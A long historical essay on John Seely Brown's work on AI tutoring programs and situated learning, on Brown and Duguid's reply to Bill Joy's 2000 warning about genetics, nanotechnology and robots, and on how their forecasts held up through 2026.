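# John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's reply to Bill Joy's warning about technology

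## From AI tutors to The Social Life of Information, 1966–2000

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned in the magazine *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could end humanity. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid replied the same month, arguing that Joy had considered only the technologies and missed the social forces that slow and redirect them.

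Brown came to that view as a computer scientist who had worked on artificial intelligence. According to his website, he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics at Brown University in 1962 and a doctorate in computer and communication sciences at the University of Michigan in 1970. He spent much of the 1970s building tutoring programs, partly at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He then moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, which he directed from 1990 until June 2000. CASBS's *John Seely Brown*, a profile from a research center at Stanford University, lists him as chief scientist of Xerox until April 2002.

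Brown's first publication, in 1966, was about a computer simulation of how small children perceive the world, an odd subject for a computer science student. He explained the choice to the speaker who introduced him at a conference of the American Association for Higher Education (1999). He said he had worked his way through graduate school at the Mental Health Research Institute and "just got hooked on how infants learned to perceive things". Learning remained his subject for the next three decades, though he gradually stopped treating it as something that happens within one person's mind.

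### Programs that taught

SOPHIE was a tutor for people learning to repair electronic equipment. *SOPHIE* (1974), by Brown and Burton, described a working program that users could reach over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A student typed questions in ordinary English, took measurements on a simulated circuit with a fault in it, and proposed causes. The program could check a proposed cause by simulating the circuit with that fault and comparing the result with the student's measurements. Because much of its reasoning came from simulation, it did not need a stored answer for every question. The US Air Force's Human Resources Laboratory issued a report on the system by Brown, Bell and Burton, *Sophisticated instructional environment for teaching electronic troubleshooting*.

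A later version, SOPHIE III, also taught strategy. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Training*, the program showed how it would find the defective part of a circuit, explained its steps and asked the trainee to predict the next measurement. The trainee then worked alone to find a fault by measuring, guessing and swapping parts.

Brown and Richard Burton turned to arithmetic with BUGGY. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) suggested that a pupil whose wrong subtractions look careless may be faithfully following a faulty procedure, like a computer program with a bug in it. They wanted to explain why a student made a mistake, whereas earlier methods only identified it.

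A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will get 253 − 118 wrong. The pupil works out 8 − 3 = 5 in the units column, 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens and 2 − 1 = 1 in the hundreds, and writes 145 instead of 135. The same pupil will correctly answer a problem that needs no borrowing, such as 374 − 152.

One wrong answer is not enough for a diagnosis, however. Another pupil may know how to borrow ten for the units column but forget to take one away from the tens. That pupil also writes 145. A second problem separates the two:

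| Procedure the pupil follows | 253 − 118 | 542 − 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 135 | 275 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 145 | 325 |
| Borrow ten, but never reduce the next column | 145 | 385 |

BUGGY represented subtraction as a "procedural network", which breaks the skill into smaller steps. Replacing a correct step with a faulty one makes the network produce the answers that a pupil with that bug would give. Diagnosis is then a search for the bug, or combination of bugs, whose answers match the pupil's.

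In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and Kurt VanLehn reported that their group had used BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY to analyze the work of thousands of students and had compiled an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. VanLehn later wrote in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that the main finding was a surprisingly large variety of bugs. Brown and VanLehn proposed repair theory to explain where these bugs come from. According to the theory, a pupil who gets stuck partway through an incomplete procedure improvises a way to carry on.

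Brown and Burton saw bugs as errors that students could learn from, as well as things to remove. Burton and Brown (1979) called a bug constructive when the student has enough information to notice the wrong result, work out its cause and correct it. They thought a computer coach should supply whatever information the student lacks.

*Observations about the application of artificial intelligence research to education* counted this line of research among the more significant recent efforts in computer instruction, and described its main theme as the psychological modeling of the student. That description is fair, and it also indicates what the models left out. BUGGY includes a pupil and a procedure, but no classmates, no teacher and no reason to subtract 118 from 253.

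### Why AM and EURISKO appeared to work

Brown's other notable contribution to AI was to explain the success of AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that explored elementary mathematics. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how he gave AM some basic notions from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about which ideas were worth pursuing. Within an hour AM had rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as unique factorization (every whole number above one is a product of primes in exactly one way).

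Its successor, EURISKO, was supposed to discover new heuristics as well, but it became famous for winning a war game. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how Lenat used it to design the fleet that won the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown credited AM's results mainly to representation, the language used to express its concepts, although its heuristics were an obvious explanation. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by making small changes to old ones. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then applying itself to the remaining items. If the comparison of first items is deleted, the program tests only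 whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

Such lucky hits were common because Lisp has mathematical foundations, so a small change to a Lisp definition of a mathematical concept had a good chance of producing another mathematical concept. Heuristics have no such connection to Lisp. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of change to useful heuristics "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". To fix this, he created a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of separate entries, so that a small change would again tend to produce a meaningful result.

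Lenat had been moving toward this explanation for some time. In a draft reply to critics, Lenat (1982) called the making and testing of tiny Lisp programs a fundamental source of AM's power. In 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted that AM had shown interesting and novel behavior but judged it a "methodological failure of AI" because researchers had not gone on to study why it succeeded and where it failed.

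In the 1984 paper, Lenat and Brown used the case to ask where the meaning of a machine's discoveries "really" resides. Part of the answer lies outside the program, because people had designed Lisp and picked a subject that happened to suit it. An observer who looked only at AM's output would have credited the program with abilities that did not carry over to the next subject.

### The turn to social study

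According to a speaker at the American Association for Higher Education, who drew on Brown's résumé and a call to a colleague, Brown was convinced by the late 1970s that models of individual cognition left out important social dimensions of learning. At PARC he set up a laboratory of about 75 researchers, including anthropologists and other social scientists, to study natural and artificial intelligence and how organizations learn. In 1986 he helped found the nonprofit Institute for Research on Learning.

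"Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning" (1989), which Brown wrote with Allan Collins and Duguid, is the best-known statement of the new position. They argued that knowledge is partly a product of the activity, setting and culture in which people acquire and use it, so schools cannot simply teach it separately from them. They recommended "cognitive apprenticeship", in which a learner picks up a way of thinking by working alongside people who already practice it. The psychologist Lee Shulman traced this idea to Brown's curiosity about people who have no formal training but perform tasks that seem to require it.

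Brown gave his own reasons, those of a research manager, to Gill (2001) in *Technology, Society, and the Future*. He recalled saying, when Xerox was recruiting him in the mid-1970s, that technologists would be able to build virtually anything and that the limits would come from what people could understand and comfortably use. He wanted radical innovation and expected to find it in the gaps between disciplines. Radical innovation also changes social practices, so somebody at PARC had to know what those practices were. By luck, he also met Duguid, a historian of Portuguese commerce in the 17th and 18th centuries, and the two worked well together.

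Brown's AI work may also belong on this list, but that is an inference. He mentioned neither BUGGY nor AM in the interview, and he was recalling a remark some twenty-five years old. Still, a researcher who had catalogued bugs in individual pupils, and had then seen AM's apparent insight explained by a good match between a language and a subject, might well start to look at what surrounds a mind or a program.

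In 1983 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people trying to use a supposedly friendly Xerox copier. Her report *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) names Jeanette Blomberg and Julian Orr as anthropological colleagues at PARC. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that Brown showed one of the films at headquarters. In it, Ronald Kaplan, a leading computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, struggled for more than an hour and a half and never got their copy. An angry manager demanded to know whether Brown had found the two men on the loading dock.

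### The case against technofuturism

In *The Social Life of Information* (2000), Brown and Duguid applied these lessons more broadly, to the forecasts that accompanied the internet boom. They complained that forecasters treated every human activity as information processing. On that view, a library stores information and a university provides it, so better information technology must replace both. Brown and Duguid called this tunnel vision because the forecasters saw the technology and left out the people and institutions around it.

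Brown and Duguid often take their examples from Xerox. Copiers used to carry flip cards with instructions, and as the cards became harder to navigate, someone suggested a second set to explain the first. Another example is the use of paper in offices. *Business Week* announced in 1975 that the paperless office was close, but printers and copiers ran faster and longer over the following decade. PARC contributed to this. Brown told Gill that its researchers created the bitmapped screen as part of the effort to do away with paper, and then needed a laser printer to print what the screen could show.

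Brown and Duguid use "endism" to mean the habit, encouraged by tunnel vision, of predicting that a new technology will finish off an old institution. They list forecasts of the end of the press, brokers, firms, universities, politics, government, cities and the nation-state. They accept that many particular organizations will not survive, but deny that people will therefore manage without organizations, "with only information by their side". They also suspect some wishful thinking, since the occupations said to be doomed are so often unpopular ones, such as car sales. Their best example is the meter reader, a job whose end writers announced in 1952, 1970 and 1995.

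What Brown and Duguid call 6-D vision is a more respectable version of the same error. The Ds are six trends that futurists expected information technology to drive: demassification, decentralization, denationalization, despacialization, disintermediation (the removal of middlemen) and disaggregation. Brown and Duguid object to following each trend in a straight line, as if society could only move from large units to small ones, though they do not say that any of the trends is imaginary.

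Brown and Duguid's argument about firms is an example of their method. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that firms form when an organization can find trading partners, strike bargains and enforce them more cheaply than individuals in a market can. Two business writers, Larry Downes and Chunka Mui, reasoned that information technology was lowering these transaction costs, and derived a "Law of Diminishing Firms". Microsoft seemed to support this, since it had overtaken General Motors in market value with barely 25,000 employees to GM's roughly 600,000. Brown and Duguid answered that Microsoft was growing, that 1998 was on course to be the first year with two trillion dollars of mergers, and that seven of the ten largest mergers in history had taken place in the first six months of that year. They argued that large networks favor large firms and that information technology is very good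 at exploiting large networks.

They found decentralization similarly complicated. Before the telegraph, colonial administrators had to make most decisions on the spot because messages home took too long. The telegraph let officials in the capital make them instead. US Navy commanders resisted ship-to-shore radio because it threatened their autonomy in the same way. Removing middlemen can also centralize control if it leaves fewer, larger intermediaries, in which case two of the six Ds conflict.

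All this is good evidence against a law that runs in one direction, but it gives little support to any particular forecast. Brown and Duguid are careful not to replace a law of shrinking firms with a law of growing ones. A reader who wants to know what will happen to banks or universities learns mainly that several forces affect them. Their collection of predictions also includes only failures. Nobody has counted the forecasts from the same period that came true, and Brown and Duguid themselves said that Moore's Law, the prediction that computing power on a chip would double about every eighteen months, had held.

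### Bots, brokers and copier technicians

In the chapter "Agents and Angels", Brown and Duguid discussed bots, software agents that search, communicate or negotiate for a person. Enthusiasts expected bots to act as trustworthy butlers. In its review of the book, Publishers Weekly (2000) highlighted the reply that people trust one another because of deep social ties, which logic alone cannot capture. A bot might find a price, but much of what a good human agent does for a client depends on judgment and on the agent's standing with other people.

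They reason similarly about middle managers. The prediction that computers will replace managers holds only if managers do nothing more than collect, filter and pass on information. Brown gave Gill a more everyday example, the produce distributor whom online exchanges hoped to cut out. A distributor knows how ripeness varies with the season and what each farmer means by the words he uses for his crop. The example is a strong point against a program that only moves data from seller to buyer. It is weaker against a program that could learn what the distributor knows, and the argument needs a further reason to think that software never will.

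Brown and Duguid drew their fullest picture of such knowledge from research on copier technicians. Julian Orr did the fieldwork, though later accounts sometimes credit the research to Brown and Duguid. PARC had hired Orr in 1979 to provide technical support. By 1984, according to Brand, he was studying the company's repair technicians with encouragement from Brown, then a laboratory manager. Orr took the technicians' three-week training course before he went out with them, and he published the results in *Talking about Machines* (Orr 1996).

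Xerox gave its technicians manuals built as decision trees, which directed them from each test to another page. Orr found that the machines failed in ways the manuals did not cover, and that technicians solved the hardest problems by talking. They ate together when they could and exchanged what Orr called war stories. In one story, a new circuit board had changed the way a copier failed. A short in a part called a dicorotron now shut the machine down and displayed an error code that pointed to other components. The manual's entry for that code did not cover dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours on the fault before discovering that, if they let the machine crash often enough, a different code would occasionally appear and lead them to the right part. Anyone who had heard the story could find the fault without repeating their search.

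Brown recalled of the manuals that "A, they were useless; and B, you looked like a fool" carrying one. He exaggerated a little, because the technicians valued the schematic diagrams, which showed how a machine's parts connected and so helped them reason about a fault. Written information served them badly when it was meant to replace their thinking rather than support it. Many people at headquarters read Orr's study as proof of how much company time the technicians spent chatting.

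Brown and Duguid believed that forecasters similarly overlook social life on a larger scale. They recall that forecasters in the 1950s confidently predicted that local and even household nuclear plants would supply all electricity, at no cost, by the end of the century. Those forecasters underestimated the technical problems and did not foresee the environmental movement. Both got in the way, so it is unclear from this example how much of the delay society caused, but it does show what a forecast based on the technology alone can miss. Brown and Duguid also cite railways, a technology that succeeded and spread with astonishing speed, though social forces still determined where the lines ran, how they ran and who ran them.

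Brown used the term co-evolution for the view that technology and society continually shape each other. He contrasted it with technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines social outcomes. His website dates *The Social Life of Information* to February 2000 and the reply to Joy, in the magazine *The Industry Standard*, to April 24.

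## Bill Joy's warning and the reply, 2000–2001

In October 1999 Joy gave a brief talk on the ethics of new technology at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. *Wired* published an expanded version in April 2000, according to the editor's note to Joy (2000), *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. In that version, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of such machines as science fiction. He now calculated that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough to build an intelligent robot.

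Joy's argument starts from the weapons of the 20th century, which were hard to make. A nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programs. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would remove these obstacles, because knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Unlike bombs, the organisms, devices and programs they produce can also self-replicate, or copy themselves without human help. A virus or tiny machine can therefore do harm out of all proportion to its maker's resources. The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reported that Joy later compared the result to giving everyone on a plane a button that could crash it.

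Joy feared a different disaster from each technology. Someone might create a plague through genetic engineering, by accident or on purpose. Nanotechnology might produce "gray goo", swarms of molecular machines that outcompete natural life and destroy the biosphere. Intelligent robots might build copies of themselves and become a species that displaces humans. Companies were developing all three technologies for profit and had no financial incentive to publicize the dangers.

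Joy considered two defenses and rejected both. Settling other planets would leave most people behind, and the same problems might follow those who left. Shields would themselves be dangerous. An artificial immune system against nanomachines, for example, might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, giving up research on technologies judged too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering companies as well as governments, and scientists willing to blow the whistle. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom, but he did not say exactly which research should stop.

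### The short reply

Brown and Duguid first answered Joy in a magazine article of a few pages, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accepted that Joy had seen a technological juggernaut clearly, but thought he had missed the controls. A yearbook of the American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted the article with the date April 13, eleven days earlier than the date on Brown's website. Joy's essay appears in the same volume, according to Foresight Institute's *AAAS examines impacts of nanotechnology*.

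They began with the household nuclear plants from their book. The forecasters had reasoned that reactors would become smaller and cheaper and go into mass production, which looks inescapable if one considers only the technology. Brown and Duguid now credited environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with slowing nuclear power "to a crawl".

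Joy had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid replied that society and technology co-evolve. They argued that governments, courts, markets, professional networks and social movements act as brakes, and had already redirected gunpowder, the printing press and the railroad. They then discussed each of his three technologies in turn.

Brown and Duguid's clearest case was genetic engineering. A year earlier, the big chemical and agricultural companies had seemed unstoppable. Since then, protesters in the Third World had opposed Cargill's patents, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting modified food. The case shows how quickly public opposition can upset an industry's plans. But Joy had himself noted the public's unease about modified food, and said his main concern was the narrower one that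 someone would make a plague. A boycott would not stop a person who wants to release a virus, because that person, unlike a company, doesn't need customers.

Brown and Duguid said nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage. Two of its main proponents, Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler, had worked with them at PARC, designing and simulating molecular devices on a computer. The simulations showed that such devices were possible in theory, but nobody had worked out in any detail how to turn a simulation into a working system. Brown and Duguid guessed that useful systems were decades away. Joy expected the key breakthrough within twenty years, so the two sides disagreed less about timing than their tone suggests. Brown and Duguid advised planners to consult the public early.

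Brown and Duguid were more dismissive of robots. They argued that machines could not learn in any significant way, so common sense would be beyond them "for a long time to come". Their book had already found that bots lacked judgment, and they saw bots as complementing people rather than competing with them. They thought robots were most handicapped by their lack of a social life, since people learn to speak, think and judge among other people. Artificial life, they argued, would remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it, at least until machines could survive a committee meeting, join a union or pass a law. This part of the reply follows naturally from Brown's work on learning, but it rests on what machines could do in 2000, while Joy was writing about 2030.

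Brown and Duguid thought Joy's underlying mistake was to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps as trivial once someone had taken the first. They listed three of his leaps: from genetic engineering to a plague, from simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a species of robots. The first two fairly describe gaps in Joy's essay, but the third joins passages that he had kept apart. He mentioned peptides as a sign that self-replication might be more common in nature than people had thought. Separately, he claimed that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step" to a robot species, which is much more plausible than a leap from peptides.

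### What the longer version added

The fuller reply appeared as a chapter in Peter Denning's collection *The Invisible Future*, and the National Science Foundation printed it in its 2001 report on nanotechnology and society. In this version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) kept the order of the original reply and many of its sentences, but they were a little less confident. They had first written that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with the abilities of a five-year-old, and they changed this to "almost as far". They also now described useful nanotechnology as "many years" away instead of decades.

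They also found better examples. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium would heat and light every home and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power a car. He admitted that none of this worked yet, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Brown and Duguid blamed technical problems and cost as well as protest, and mentioned the interests of gas and coal producers. This account is more convincing than the one they gave in 2000, although it gives society less credit for slowing the technology.

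Brown and Duguid added the case of StarLink, a genetically modified corn that got into the grain supply. Its maker, Aventis CropScience, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, and the cleanup was costing hundreds of millions. They answered Joy's warning about robots with a poll from a conference on humanoid machines at MIT. Experts there collectively gave a rating of zero, on a scale from zero to five, to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings.

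The most important addition is Brown and Duguid's argument that replicators depend on their surroundings, whereas Joy had written as if a replicator, once loose, needed nothing further from anyone. An Australasian seaweed was spreading over the sea floor off France and California because it had found a suitable place with no predators. A virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys the environment it needs. People can therefore fight a replicator by changing its surroundings, as they did against disease with sanitary codes, hand washing and campaigns against spitting in public. Computer users can disconnect from the network. Merkle had written that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled settings, so Brown and Duguid expected the first ones to be weak, and easy to control through the special conditions they needed.

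This is a good argument about nanomachines and robots, which would have to find energy and materials in a world not built for them. It is less reassuring about disease, because the environment of a human virus is people. Natural selection may favor viruses that spare their hosts, but somebody who designs one to kill is under no such pressure. Brown and Duguid answered that human hosts, unlike seaweeds, can organize against whatever is killing them. They also thought that biology laboratories watched one another closely enough to discourage leaks, trace their source and spread the knowledge needed for a cure. They stressed that an accidental or malicious release would still be grave, but doubted that it could destroy humanity.

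Brown and Duguid also warned against overreaction. Their example was Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food. He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows in each period only by its original amount. After eight such periods, in about 2000, there would be 2⁸ = 256 times as many people and only 1 + 8 = 9 times as much food. World population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. They said Malthus's projection had provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of 19th-century Britain, and they feared that exaggerated warnings about technology could similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury.

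The figures are weaker evidence against Malthus than they seem. He thought hunger would prevent the population from growing 256-fold, and sixfold growth is even below the ninefold increase in food that he took as the limit. Brown and Duguid make a stronger objection in one of their notes. If scarcity alone limited family size, families would be smallest in poor countries and largest in rich ones, but roughly the opposite is true. Malthus had left out the social reasons for having fewer children.

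The danger of repression is relevant to relinquishment, since Joy himself expected his proposed inspections to meet strong resistance over privacy and freedom of action. But Brown and Duguid did not examine those inspections. They described his proposal as asking principled individuals to refuse dangerous work, and objected that it neglected institutions. Joy did ask scientists to refuse such work, but he also asked for treaties and a verification system, which are institutions, so the disagreement was narrower than Brown and Duguid made it appear.

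Brown and Duguid proposed inventing new institutions. They used the political scientist Robert Putnam's example of the United States around 1900, when cars, telephones and electric power arrived along with mass migration and crowded, corrupt cities. Americans responded within a few decades with antitrust law and many new associations, including the American Red Cross, the NAACP and the Sierra Club. The nuclear age also led to new institutions, such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into institutions as into technology. They did not say what the new institutions should be or who would have the power to stop an experiment.

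### Prophets who prevent their own prophecies

Brown and Duguid had used Malthus very differently in the short reply. There they presented him and the novelist H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush a society that could not keep up, as examples of self-unfulfilling prophecy, a warning that proves false because people heed it. They wrote that Malthus and Wells, by raising the alarm, "helped prevent the very future they were so certain would come about". They gave no evidence that anyone had averted famine because of Malthus. In the 2001 version they attributed the failure of his forecast to changes that had nothing to do with his warning. Farms became more productive, and families moved to cities and had fewer children. They also replaced Wells with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as the example of someone whose warning helps to prevent disaster.

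Oppenheimer fits the role better, because new nuclear institutions did follow his warnings. He could also tell real dangers from fantasies, and in 1945 he said bluntly that nuclear units would not run cars and airplanes. But Joy had presented Oppenheimer's story as a failure. After the war Oppenheimer worked on a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The version that went to the United Nations in 1946 was never adopted, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Society did not prevent this arms race, though it did slow nuclear power. Brown and Duguid drew most of their lessons from nuclear power, while Joy drew his from the bomb.

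The argument also has a logical problem. Brown and Duguid used the failure of past forecasts to suggest that Joy's was exaggerated, but if a warning fails because people act on it, its failure is not evidence that the danger was small. The reply mentions one such case, the Y2K computer date problem, as a consequence that society forestalled. When January 2000 passed quietly, a successful repair and a false alarm would have looked much the same to most people. People who relax because such warnings usually come to nothing may stop taking the precautions that prevent the harm.

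By 2001 Brown and Duguid had acknowledged that past errors do not entitle society to ignore a new prophecy, and that society must act to prove the prophet wrong. They denied that they were encouraging complacency and said that control would take "careful analysis, difficult collective decision making, and very hard work". They hoped and believed that Joy would be wrong, and said this would make him all the more right to have raised the alarm. On this reading, people still have to build many of the brakes, a much less confident position than the opening of the short article.

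Timing is the harder problem. Much of the opposition to nuclear power that Brown and Duguid described came after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. StarLink's maker paid for its mistake after the corn had spread. Societies often learn this way, which works when they survive the first mistake with enough time to prevent the next. Joy was afraid of mistakes that nobody could undo. He wrote that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accidents with replicating machines, that knowledge could not be taken back once it was released, and that leaving the right thing until last might mean losing the chance to do it. He also thought the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly, without the large and difficult final step that had preceded the first atomic test.

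Brown and Duguid's best response is their claim that replicators will be feeble at first. If so, people will see small failures before large ones and can learn from them. It matters more whether this holds for every technology on Joy's list than how many past prophets were wrong, and Brown and Duguid make the case in detail only for machines.

### Other critics, and Joy's answer

Most of the other well-known replies attacked Joy's remedy, relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's concern and wrote that he often ended up defending him against people who thought the technologies impossible. He rejected only the abandonment of whole fields, which he expected to drive research underground, and supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines able to replicate in the natural environment. The philosopher Max More, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't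 Relinquish, the Future* (2000), also took the dangers of nanotechnology and runaway AI seriously, but considered genetic engineering a minor danger by comparison. He called relinquishment unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to it, and "ethically appalling", because it would deny cures to the sick. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos disputed the danger as well. In the excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he doubted that faster chips would become smarter or lead to self-replication. He also doubted that anyone could judge a technology in advance, when people still could not agree whether cars had been a good thing. Brown and Duguid fall between these positions, because they accepted that the technologies were dangerous but thought extinction unlikely, and preferred many social controls to a ban.

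Kurzweil's reply also contains a challenge to Brown and Duguid's, although he did not address it to them. He agreed that forecasters overestimate the near future because they leave out necessary details, which is the error of counting from three to a million. But he thought they underestimate the distant future because they assume progress will continue at its present speed, when it is accelerating. If he was right, the intervening steps are still necessary, but people may take them much faster than Brown and Duguid expected.

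Joy gave a similar answer to the social argument in 2000, without mentioning Brown and Duguid. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, and that society's ways of making collective decisions were not keeping up. He did not explain where the number came from. He also said that the necessary institutions did not exist and that people would have to develop them. But he did not think the future was fixed. He told the online magazine *Salon* that people had designed the Constitution and the economic system, and that he was hopeful because they could choose what was in their interest. T0Morrow (2000) quoted that interview in *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, two days before the date on the short reply.

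Brown partly agreed with Joy. In 2001 he still complained to Gill that predictions of utopia and of doom both left society out, but he said that the accelerating speed of some advances required people to "strive harder" to develop the social and institutional mechanisms that keep co-evolution going.

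## How the forecasts fared and what the authors revised, 2001–2026

Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy contained few dates, so parts of it are hard to check. But they said what they expected of each of his three technologies, and they relied on nuclear power as proof that society can slow a technology down. These claims can now be checked against another 25 years of history for all four technologies.

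### Crops, reactors and nanomachines

In April 2000 Brown and Duguid thought that supporters of genetically modified crops would have to educate the public about the drawbacks and benefits for the technology to advance, but it advanced without much public education. Farmers planted 44.2 million hectares of modified crops in 2000, according to ISAAA, an organization that promotes the crops. The market research firm AgbioInvestor estimated about 210 million hectares for 2024, nearly five times as much. Yet the public remained wary. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% of people called genetically modified food unsafe to eat, and 13% called it safe. The industry could grow anyway because its customers are farmers, and most of the harvest is soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, which mainly reach consumers indirectly, through animal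 feed, cloth or oil.

Opponents had more influence over which crops farmers grew, and where. Farmers in the European Union grow a single type of modified maize, mostly in Spain. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004. Philippine regulators approved "golden rice", which is engineered to supply vitamin A, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024.

Monsanto's retreat from sterile seeds, which the reply cited, has lasted. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton seed company had patented a way to make a crop's seeds infertile, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Monsanto promised in October 1999 not to sell such seeds. In 2000 the member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving field tests, and they reaffirmed this in 2006. No company has brought the seeds to market. This is a clear success for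 social restraint on technology, though Monsanto gave up less than it seems, since it could use patents and contracts to stop farmers from saving seed.

Nuclear power expanded little for another two decades. The United States had 104 working reactors in 2000 and 94 in 2025. Reactors worldwide generated slightly more electricity in 2024 than in the previous record year, 2006, but their share of all electricity had fallen from about 17% in the 1990s to 9%. Protest explains little of the later stall in the United States. Two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia had licenses, political support and federal loan guarantees, but they still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost roughly $35 billion against an early estimate of $14 billion.

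Data centers later increased the demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and projected about 945 by 2030. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner, Constellation, had closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and later set 2027 as the target for restarting it. Brown and Duguid had listed the worried neighbors of Three Mile Island among the forces that slowed nuclear power. Some of those forces turned out to be weaker than they had looked once Microsoft wanted the electricity, largely for AI.

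Nanotechnology has developed much as Brown and Duguid expected. In 2000 they judged useful systems to be "probably decades away", and nobody has yet built the general-purpose molecular assembler that Joy had in mind. Researchers have made things that copy themselves in a limited sense. A group at New York University (He et al., 2017) made small rafts of folded DNA that doubled in number with each cycle of temperature and ultraviolet light, giving more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. The researchers had to supply the building blocks and run the cycles. Kriegman and colleagues (2021) found that clusters of frog cells swimming in a dish pushed loose cells into piles, some of which became new clusters. This lasted a few generations and depended on a supply of loose cells.

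Neither system could survive outside the laboratory, which fits the argument Brown and Duguid took from Merkle in 2001 that early replicators would need carefully controlled conditions. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not require free-roaming replicators. The twenty years Joy gave for the key breakthrough ended in 2020.

### A machine with the abilities of a five-year-old

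Brown and Duguid's forecast about AI fared worst. They had written that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old.

Language is the clearest case. Brown and Duguid wrote that talking machines followed routes designed to avoid the full complexities of human speech, and that real robots were far less chatty than C-3PO in *Star Wars*. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then identify the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a character, judges picked it over the human 73% of the time.

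Machines have done well on a test of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them. In a Winograd schema, a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the program has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Kocijan and colleagues (2023) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several systems had passed 90% by 2019, but they doubt that the test measured common sense very well.

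Models' social skills can be compared with those of children of almost the right age. Psychologists test whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief, for example about what is inside a mislabeled bag. Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, wrote 40 such tasks with 16 prompts each. Some prompts were controls in which the person's belief was true or the contents and label were swapped. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. A 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Ullman (2023) had found that an older model failed when the story changed slightly, for instance when the bag became transparent. Kosinski's controls address part of that objection, but they do not settle whether the model understands other minds or has learned a very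 good substitute.

The forecast's basic error was about learning, on which the reply's doubts about common sense depended. Most of the systems described above got their abilities by learning from data, though a child still learns from much less. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that the models receive between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language data as children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, still uses a "digital child" as one of three stories about the limits of AI.

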